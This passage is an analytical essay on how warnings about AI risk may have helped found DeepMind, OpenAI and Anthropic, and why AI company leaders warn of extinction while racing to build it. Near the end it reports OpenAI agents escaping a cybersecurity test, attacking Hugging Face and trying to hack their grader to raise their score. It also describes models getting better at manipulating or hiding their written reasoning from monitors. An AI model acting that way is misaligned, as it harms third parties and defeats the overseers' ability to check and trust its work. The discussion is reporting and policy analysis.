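Two years later, Hassabis gave Elon Musk a warning of his own. According to Readly's *The control key* (2023), Musk explained in the canteen of his rocket factory that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to his list of threats. In Mallaby's account to the Council on Foreign Relations, Hassabis said that if his AI wanted to follow Musk to Mars, it would build its own rocket. Musk said "Oh", was silent for a long time, and then said he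 thought he wanted to do AI too.

This may be the clearest example of someone hearing that a machine is dangerous and deciding to build it. But Mallaby was telling a funny story about a private conversation, so the exact words may not be reliable. Hassabis, who gave the warning, was also building the machine himself. Musk therefore had good reason to conclude from him that AI was dangerous and that sensible people were working on it anyway. Someone who wanted everyone to stop could not have given him that second idea.

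Musk invested in DeepMind, then tried to buy it. Hassabis turned him down in early 2014 and sold the company to Google, partly because Musk could not supply enough computing power. The same year, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which spread the case for fearing advanced AI well beyond Yudkowsky's readers. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* says Musk and Altman both read it and both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. That year, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

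On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman sent Elon Musk an email that is almost a textbook example of the race inference. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released during the two men's legal dispute, includes it in full. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied within two hours that this was probably worth a conversation. A month later, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI".

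This email is the best evidence for the claim that the warnings had this effect, because Altman wrote it privately, years before he had any reason to assign blame. Fear of AI clearly influenced his decision. He had also considered halting AI development, as campaigners now ask, and rejected it as impossible. His argument depended on that rejection and on the prospect of Google building AI first.

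Musk's messages are mostly about who would control advanced AI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April he explained that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI to keep any single company or person from controlling AI. Yudkowsky and Soares complain in their book that many founders of AI companies worried chiefly about the wrong people controlling superintelligence and never mentioned that the superintelligence itself might end up in control. That complaint accurately describes Musk's emails, but it is a little unfair to Altman, who asked for safety to be a "first-class requirement", and to OpenAI's early plans. An email that OpenAI has published proposes requiring board approval for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

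Other motives were less noble. Mallaby thinks that Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century and resented losing DeepMind. Musk had also quarrelled with Google's Larry Page, who told him that worrying about machines replacing humanity was "speciesist". Hassabis had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, where they heard the company's plans. They later backed a rival, OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. He had hoped that the best researchers would work on superintelligence in one team, which he thought safest, and OpenAI ended that hope.

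Landau-Taylor gives most of the immediate credit for OpenAI to a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in early 2015. Musk and Ilya Sutskever both signed an open letter there about the importance of making AI safe, and within the year they were among OpenAI's founders. The timing is consistent with this, but Altman's email in May mentions Google but not the conference, and Musk had been trying to get into AI for more than a year by then. The conference may have introduced people who later worked together. Altman's dinner in Menlo Park, where he discussed the project with Musk, Sutskever, Dario Amodei and other researchers, deserves at least as much credit.

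At least one person warned the founders about their plan to give AI research away. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, wrote to Musk that doing so might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. But nobody in the exchange suggested that they reconsider building it.

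### Anthropic's founders and funders

Anthropic owes more to the warnings than either of the others. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. They had come to think OpenAI was moving recklessly, and said they wanted to put safety first. Many early employees belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. By then the movement ranked AI among the greatest dangers to humanity, and its donors provided much of the company's early funding.

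| Year | Company | Funder | Sum | Funder's link to the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind | Peter Thiel | About $2 million | Donor to Yudkowsky's institute |
| 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million | Foundation close to effective altruism |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Jaan Tallinn | $25 million, in a round of $124 million | Co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| 2022 | Anthropic | FTX | $500 million | Its chief executive was a leading effective altruist donor |

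DeepMind might not have existed without Thiel's two million. Open Philanthropy's thirty million arrived more than a year after OpenAI opened, so it had no part in the founding, although it gave the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on the board. Musk had insisted on announcing a billion dollars of commitments in 2015 and promised to cover whatever others didn't. The grant was 3% of that billion, but it may have been a much larger share of what OpenAI could actually spend, since commitments are not always paid.

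Amodei's group helped speed up the field before they left OpenAI. In January 2020 several of them published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power and adjustable parameters. Competitors could use it to decide where to invest. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei had also argued that OpenAI should enlarge its language model as fast as possible but hold back the release, so that careful people would be ahead and have time to make it safe. He wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when researchers considered a project large if it used a few dozen. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually, but Altman and other leaders sided with Amodei, and the result was GPT-3.

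So fear of what a careless company might do became an argument for hurrying, at a company whose founders had started with the same argument about Google. Amodei might have wanted a bigger model anyway, since he had come to think that scaling was perhaps the fastest path to AGI, and ambitious researchers tend to want more computing power. But he could also argue for one on safety grounds, and that argument persuaded his colleagues.

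Anthropic also added a competitor. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had one but was holding it back. A company founded to be more careful than OpenAI may therefore have hastened the launch that started the present boom.

### Landau-Taylor's case

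Landau-Taylor draws on much of this history to accuse the people who feared AI of helping to build it. In his account, they told software entrepreneurs, the sort of people who would try to build superintelligence, that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and then supplied money and staff. From 2015, leading effective altruists invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences, and they did not openly criticise the companies until 2022. He compares them to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to coal-burning power stations being built.

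He also says that they knew the risk. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the rationalist community, which had grown up around Yudkowsky's writings, why they expected their campaign to help when it might inspire people to do the research they feared. One was then the head of MIRI. Both already knew the argument and agreed that making things worse was "an entirely plausible outcome". He writes that neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risks.

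This is one man's memory of conversations twelve years earlier, and he was writing an attack on the people concerned. It is still plausible, because the argument was familiar in those circles and a thoughtful person could hardly have denied the possibility. If he remembers correctly, the result was foreseeable, though the two leaders can still defend themselves by saying that they expected other people to build AGI anyway and wanted somebody to work on its safety in the meantime.

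Landau-Taylor admits that the prediction was partly wrong. He and others had imagined safety researchers racing to beat a credible foreign project, as in the space race, but instead American companies competed for profit. He treats this as a detail, but it weakens his case, because the fear of a rival superpower could have come largely from the warnings, while companies compete for profit whether or not anyone has warned them about extinction.

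Unlike most people who use his argument, he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and he calls what the entrepreneurs achieved "the greatest breakthroughs in AI of my lifetime". He accuses the warners of failing by their own standards and of being about to repeat the mistake with governments, not of having endangered anyone.

### Publicity, money and the call to stop

Torres and Landau-Taylor both move quickly between several things that people in Yudkowsky's circle did. Some publicised the idea that superintelligence was possible and would matter enormously. Some gave money to AI companies or introduced the founders to people with money. Much later, some called for a halt. For each of these, the evidence that it had an effect is quite different.

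The founders certainly knew the work of people who warned about AI. Legg had read Yudkowsky's mailing list, Altman says that Yudkowsky got him and his colleagues interested in AGI, and both Altman and Musk knew Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that MIRI's warnings were known as the ones "you needed to dismiss" to work on building AGI. This is only partly true of these founders, who repeated the warnings in public and dismissed only the conclusion that they themselves would fail.

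MIRI's message in those years may have made this easier. Yudkowsky and Soares summarise its first message as a prediction that somebody would develop superintelligence, followed by the question "Shouldn't someone start work on that challenge right away", meaning the challenge of making it safe. That message did not include a request not to build superintelligence. An ambitious reader with access to investors could easily decide to be that "someone", and could think that the best place to work on safety was a company building it.

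The danger of AI may have made building it more attractive. Mallaby says that every early AI laboratory began with people insisting that they mustn't destroy humanity. He had worried about how to raise the comparison with Robert Oppenheimer tactfully, but the founders raised it themselves. Altman volunteered that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday. Hassabis was pleased that his first London office stood near the crossing where Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The comparison doesn't seem to have deterred either man.

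Money and introductions help a founder whether or not he believes the warning. Hassabis would presumably have spent a year seeking an invitation to any conference that gave him a minute with Thiel, even if nobody there mentioned extinction. The summit's part in founding DeepMind is therefore a fair reason to criticise its organisers' judgement, but it doesn't show that warning people about a machine makes them build it. A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on alignment research, similarly thinks that MIRI's technical work did little harm but that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI did a good deal of harm.

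The call to stop came too late to help found any of the three companies, or even xAI. Yudkowsky's appeal in TIME and the Future of Life Institute's letter both date from March 2023. They could in principle have encouraged somebody to start a later company, such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, but neither Torres nor Landau-Taylor claims that they did.

A call for a halt still publicises advanced AI. But news that AGI might be possible was far more useful to an entrepreneur in 2010, when few investors would discuss it, than in 2023, when anybody could use ChatGPT.

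### Would somebody else have built them?

The most common defence of the people who gave the warnings is that profit and cheaper computing would have produced much the same companies without the warnings. One reader of a 2023 blog post about OpenAI pointed out that Nvidia, the big technology companies and the universities had never been trying to avoid an AI race, and that a fourth-year doctoral student in the field had recently had to ask what alignment was. Most of the people who got modern AI to work had probably never thought much about Yudkowsky.

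OpenAI's early emails support this defence. In February 2016 its co-founder Greg Brockman reported that Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Musk had objected to announcing $100 million for OpenAI because it would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Scientific curiosity was also a motive. Mallaby describes Bostrom asking Geoffrey Hinton why he did AI research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

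The introduction at the summit may have brought DeepMind forward by up to three years, but it is much less likely to have brought the whole field forward by that long. In 2012 researchers showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. By late that year Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind, because he thought it too expensive and, oddly for that date, too mainstream. A little over a year later Google bought the company for about $650 million, and Facebook had offered more. If nobody had backed Hassabis in 2010, he might have had to wait until about 2013 for an investor, or might have joined Google as an employee.

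OpenAI's influence on the race is harder to dismiss. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, but its executives declined to put huge sums into language models until ChatGPT frightened them. Facebook's leaders turned down similar requests from their own staff after GPT-3 came out. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have given a team a billion dollars for something so vague. Hao concludes that scaling would not have happened when it did without OpenAI's particular mixture of billionaires, ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. One critic of Anthropic, who relies on Hao's account, guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

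If this is right, the market would have reached the same point, but later. The warnings contributed to the ideology in Hao's mixture, and perhaps helped attract some of the billionaires. Nobody can say how much each ingredient contributed, because OpenAI might have failed if any one of them had been missing.

The companies are also linked. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to compete with Google, which had just bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. An early influence on one company could therefore have affected the later ones, though less at each step. Suppose the summit raised the chance that DeepMind would exist by 2014 by 50 percentage points, and DeepMind's existence raised the chance of OpenAI's founding by 50 points. The summit then raised the chance of OpenAI's founding by 25 points. If OpenAI in turn raised the chance of something like Anthropic by 50 points, the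 summit raised that chance by about 12. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a critic can't simply credit the organisers of one conference with the entire industry.

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, and observes that, on Mallaby's own evidence, Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer adds that countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than America and China are now. On this view, a few people's choices in 2014 and 2015 mattered a great deal, and the warnings were one of several influences on those choices. Others included a failed takeover and an argument at a party.

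Some defenders compare Yudkowsky to Einstein, whom few people blame for Hiroshima, although his physics helped others understand how much energy an atom could release. The comparison is reasonable about blame, because people who publish a true idea are not usually responsible for everything others do with it, especially when they object. But it doesn't settle whether they were a cause, and it fits publicity much better than investing in a company, which goes well beyond publishing an idea.

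Today's companies are much easier to replace than DeepMind was in 2010. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if Altman tried to shut down OpenAI tomorrow, the company and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him with somebody who would keep the money coming in. That is plausible now, but the same argument would be a poor excuse for a founder or investor in 2010 if Mallaby is right that nobody was waiting to take their place.

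### What a fair test would need

A proper test would compare actual history with one in which nobody gave the warnings, but we would first have to decide which warnings to remove. Without Bostrom's book, Legg and Hassabis would still have founded DeepMind. If Yudkowsky had never written anything, the summit might not have happened, Tallinn might not have become frightened, and *Superintelligence* might have been a different book. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to*, a LessWrong post that lists several of the grants and investments, asks the more manageable question of what would have happened if particular funders had not offered their money at the start-up stage. It suggests looking at verified grants before turning to vaguer influences.

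Researchers could partly answer this question for funding if they knew which other investors each company approached, what those investors said, and how many months the company could have lasted without the investment it received. Mallaby's interviews provide some of this information for DeepMind. The case that the warnings helped with funding is weaker for Anthropic, whose founders had already built GPT-3 and would probably have found commercial backers, though perhaps fewer and on worse terms.

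The best evidence of which ideas influenced the founders is what they wrote privately at the time. Altman's email of May 2015 is public because Musk took him to court. Similar messages from DeepMind's founders in 2010 or Anthropic's in 2020 would be better evidence than any number of later interviews, because founders tend to remember noble reasons and critics tend to remember having predicted the result.

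Comparisons with other laboratories would also help. Facebook had money, computers and excellent researchers, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, disliked OpenAI's approach, and the company was slow to build huge language models. This is some evidence that belief in AGI made a difference at OpenAI. But Facebook also had a profitable business to protect, and two or three companies are far too few to separate the effect of a belief from their other differences.

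Even a good estimate of how much the warnings sped up AI would leave out what they did for safety. MIRI says it played a central role in building the field of alignment, but admits that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". The warnings might have done more good than harm if others would have built the same machines a few years later with nobody studying how to control them, but probably didn't if those years would have been quiet ones in which people learned a great deal about alignment. There is enough surviving evidence to conclude that the warners helped DeepMind to start when it did and that their ideas influenced the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not yet enough to judge whether the world would be safer if the warners had said nothing.

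## Why do AI companies warn of extinction and keep building?

When Altman proposed in 2015 that "someone other than Google" should build AI first, he drew the race inference himself. The leaders of today's AI companies still draw it, though more guardedly. They think the technology might kill everyone, they expect other people to build it anyway, and they believe the result will be better if they are among the builders. The companies have published this reasoning, so critics don't have to guess at it.

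### The less careful rival

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his company's reasoning in two essays in autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic aims for a middle way in which it builds carefully, succeeds commercially and gets companies to compete on safety.

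Amodei gave the longer argument two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He thought that the chance of disaster depended on how developers trained a model, how well they could see what it was doing inside, and whether they would hold it back when something looked wrong, rather than being fixed, as some people used to imagine. If many groups can build powerful AI, a careful company that joins them can therefore lower the total risk, provided the others copy it.

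Amodei calls this copying a "race to the top", and hiring is one way he says it works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that he isn't talking about hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one.

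Here Amodei explicitly denies the race inference, at least between companies. But later in the essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a halt. So he thinks the inference describes America's rivalry with China but not Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI.

Amodei also admits a difficulty. A company has more influence over other companies' safety practices if it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. As an invented example, suppose the world would run a 20% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic did not exist. If other companies copy its safety work and this removes a quarter of the risk, 15% is left. If the extra competition then leaves everybody less time to be careful and raises the risk by a third, the world is back at 20%, and Anthropic has made nobody safer even if it is as careful as it claims. Amodei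 thinks that the company's record supports his strategy and that people underestimate how much its rivals have copied. He may be right, but competition can also make companies rush, as when the false rumour hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT, and nobody has a good way to measure either effect.

Another problem with this rationale is that any developer can use it against any other. OpenAI's founders used it against Google, and Anthropic's used it against OpenAI. If five companies each believe that the other four are less careful than it is, at least four are mistaken.

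For employees the argument is more personal. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Joe Benton, who had just left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that his friends at AI companies feel trapped. If they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The argument works quite well for an individual researcher, who is fairly easy to replace, but less well for a whole company, because the investors and engineers who left would not automatically regroup at a less conscientious company.

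### OpenAI's chief scientist

Jakub Pachocki explained OpenAI's reasoning in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026, three days after the company released its GPT-6 Astra model. He recalled that around 2017 OpenAI had concluded that progress depended mostly on computing power. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, believing this was the only way to stay at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI".

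Pachocki now gives the same reason for pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI directs its research towards this because he believes it couldn't otherwise stay at the frontier. He adds that he doesn't mean that greatly accelerating the research is "the right collective action". He would apparently prefer everybody to go more slowly, even though his own work would speed up the field. People in an assurance game often act against such a preference when they doubt that the others will hold back.

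The best argument Pachocki sees for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and deal with rogue agents in real time. Other people's AI systems will break into computers and may help to design pathogens. This argument doesn't depend on OpenAI being more virtuous than its rivals, so it avoids the objection that everyone thinks they are the careful one. But it is partly circular, because the same race produces the models that people will need defending against. Pachocki himself warns against letting the need for defence become "an excuse for recklessness".

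Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He was specifically worried about monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which OpenAI relies on heavily. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says this is becoming less dependable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. He says models are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing any down.

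### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. That is true. He still held shares in OpenAI and could conceivably have gained from alarm about AI in general, but that seems an unlikely motive, since he had just accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and had given up a stake in Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

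His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners in its oversight.

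He also said that inside Anthropic it sometimes felt as though there was "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. This is his most useful remark for judging the companies' rationale, because Amodei's argument depends on how bad the alternatives to Anthropic are, and Coxon is describing a workplace where people have an incentive to think them worse than they are. It is one person's impression after four months, but he had also worked at OpenAI, so he had first-hand knowledge of the main target of that paranoia.

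Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him while staying in his own job. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

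Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had about 6 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, because voters had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The number of views therefore doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

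### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

Amodei published his September essay four days after Coxon's resignation. Earlier, on a podcast in July 2025, he had said he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer who "wants to slow things down" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He called some doomers' arguments that nobody can build AI safely "intellectually and morally unserious".

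By the following summer, his position was changing. In June 2026 he wrote that governments should have the legal power to block dangerous AI systems. In July he signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", along with Pachocki and more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In September he wrote that slowing development had become necessary.

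Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score. He noted that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He said Anthropic and others had had similar, milder incidents.

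He asked each leading company to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its staff and systems, and said Anthropic would do so at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Democratic governments should then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman soon committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

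This is much less than campaigners for a halt want. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He still thinks the 2023 letter made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to learn from. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wants an extra year or two "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

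Dave Karpf, who often analyzes manifestos by technology executives, thinks Amodei's concern is sincere. But Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei deplored, and he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

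Karpf's best point is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the officials who sit inside banks. Those officials are there because the law requires it. Junior staff at Anthropic earn around $400,000, and an evaluator earning a fifth of that would soon apply for a job at the company. If the company's own funders paid evaluators competitive salaries, the evaluators would hardly be independent. Amodei partly answers this objection by also asking governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, but a government that required only their presence would still have to decide who pays them.

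Even if the plan favours Anthropic, that is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because a sincere executive would also have something to gain. Critics can nearly always find such an interest, wherever the speaker stands in the race. They noticed in 2023 that a pause would let Musk catch up, and in 2026 that a slowdown might preserve Amodei's lead.

### "Only they should do it"

The most famous version of the charge against Amodei came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use. At a press briefing in Paris in June 2025, a journalist asked Huang about Amodei's prediction that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, Huang replied that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". He said Amodei also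 thought AI was too expensive for anyone else, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs, "which explains why they should be the only company building it".

On the July 2025 podcast, the interviewer raised the idea, which people attributed to Huang among others, that Amodei thinks he is the only one who can build AI safely and "therefore wants to control the entire industry". Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and insisted that he had never said anything like it. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Fortune that Amodei had never claimed "only Anthropic" could build safe and powerful AI, and that he favoured a national transparency standard that would cover Anthropic too.

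Huang quoted nothing from Amodei to support the charge, and it doesn't fit Amodei's strategy of a race to the top, which needs other companies whose standards it can raise. Huang is drawing another race inference on someone else's behalf. He starts from Amodei's view that AI is frightening and adds his own conclusion that only Anthropic should have it.

However, Amodei's critics don't need to show that he thinks only Anthropic should build AI, which he denied. Their objection also applies to his stated view that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front and that authoritarian states must not get there first. People who dislike one company appointing itself to that position won't be much reassured by its willingness to share it with OpenAI and Google.

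Huang also had a stake in the outcome, so if that discredits a speaker, it discredits both him and Amodei. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, which limit where Nvidia can sell. Nvidia responded to Amodei's interview with a statement accusing him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", which means using regulation to protect established firms from freely available models.

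### The sales pitch

A more general suspicion applies to all the companies. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He was thinking mainly of academics and journalists who accept a company's account of what its product can do but call it bad instead of good. For example, a critic who warns that targeted advertising can control people's minds is repeating the company's own pitch to advertisers.

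Others now apply the idea to companies that supply both the hype and the alarm themselves. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published a week after Coxon's resignation, Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". He also argues that the extinction fantasy draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, describes the commercial logic in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (October 2026): "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

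With the steps written out, the pitch goes like this:

1. This product might kill everyone.
2. Only an extraordinarily powerful product could do that.
3. A product that powerful will make its owners extraordinarily rich.
4. So investors should put extraordinary sums into it.

A technology can be powerful without making its investors rich. A new strain of smallpox, for example, could kill a great many people, but nobody would invest in it. Serazio's joke works because AI companies are selling general intelligence, which is supposed to be good at writing emails for the same reason that it might be good at conquest. To expect a profit, investors must also believe that the company will probably keep control of its AI and that governments will let the company sell it.

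A simple example shows when the pitch could work. Suppose a company would be worth 100 if its AI transformed the economy and nothing otherwise. Before hearing any warning, an investor thinks the AI has a 10% chance of doing so. The warning persuades the investor that the technology is twice as likely to be that powerful, but also that such powerful AI may destroy everything.

| What the investor hears | Chance that the AI is transformative | Chance of catastrophe if it is | What the company is worth |
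|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| A moderate warning | 20% | 10% | 18 |
| A grave warning | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| "Everyone dies" | 20% | 99% | 0.2 |

On these invented numbers, a warning like Hubinger's or Amodei's would raise the price, and the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book would reduce it to zero. The sales pitch therefore works in the same range of moderate danger as the argument for racing. An investor who cares only about money might ignore the risk of extinction because nobody would be left to regret the loss, but would still have to worry about a government that took the warning seriously.

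Even where the pitch works, an executive could get most of the same benefit by saying that the product is extremely powerful and safe. Huang does roughly this. He too spoke of the arrival of AGI in September 2026, and he does not predict doom. Mentioning extinction would help more only if people believe an admission more readily than a boast. That might be true of some listeners, but not of those who have read Seymour.

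Serazio's own research suggests another difficulty. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of enterprise and efficiency, in advertisements where AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. The companies apparently don't think that warning of extinction will win over customers, though he might reply that the warnings are meant for investors. He also says that the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not", so his claim is about their effect. Amodei, who rejects the accusation of hype, has described something like this effect himself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain it at all.

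Seymour's claim, at least as Jacobin summarises it, is stronger because it concerns what the insiders mean. Grice's test supports it more than it supported the claim about campaigners. A hearer who knows that the speaker sells AI can reasonably ask why they keep selling something they say might kill everyone, and one sensible answer is that the speaker thinks it will probably be worth the risk. That falls well short of a demand for investment. Several insiders also said things that would be odd in a pitch to investors. Hubinger said publicly that his company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Pachocki said that OpenAI's main way of checking its models was getting weaker.

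Jacobin adds that the talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business". That is true, but AI models also improved greatly over the same years, and customers mostly pay for what the models do. Evidence that the warnings helped would have to come from investors who put in money because of them, or from a comparison of companies that warn with similar ones that don't.

### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

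People were giving these warnings before any of the companies existed. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they told Altman and Musk, before they founded OpenAI, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also say they spoke to Amodei before he joined OpenAI, and advised him against his "relentless push to scale AIs up". These are their own accounts of the conversations, but the evidence that the warnings came before the companies doesn't depend on them. The warnings cannot have started as a way to sell chatbots, although companies may have adopted them for that purpose later.

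Some people who warn of extinction today have no AI company to promote. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at perhaps 15%, and called herself an optimist. She has since said that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable for harm, which someone promoting the industry would be unlikely to say.

Altman's record is harder to interpret. Testifying to Congress in 2023, he listed concerns about privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had blogged about in 2015. The omission is evidence against the idea that he warns of extinction simply as a sales pitch. Yudkowsky and Soares think he was being two-faced, saying one thing on his blog and another to legislators. They seem right, and this suggests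 that he expected the warning to bring regulation at least as much as money.

None of this rules out commercial motives, but a company can have them and still believe its own warnings. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but still distrusts his plan. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, and says that the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising". Similarly, a doctor who sells a treatment may honestly believe that the patient is dying. The patient would be sensible to get a second opinion on both the illness and the treatment, and to ask what the doctor has been willing to give up.

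### What the companies have given up

In early 2026, Anthropic weakened an important promise by narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk. Under the new wording, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic's rules now take less careful rivals into account. Its promise to wait applies only when it is far enough ahead to wait and still be first. If a rival is close behind, the promise lapses, because waiting would let a developer Anthropic trusts less take the lead. But Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that companies have the most reason to skimp on safety in a close race, so that is when outsiders most need the promise. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead.

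Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was just the most striking case, because it had always talked "such a big game about safety". He blamed the companies for the race, saying they had stalled regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

The change is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because a company that really believed a less careful rival would take its place would want a clause like that, as would a company that cared only about profit. But the change does show that this belief gives everybody else little protection. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise concerns AI in general, and it would not help much with a particular dangerous model while a competitor was catching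 up.

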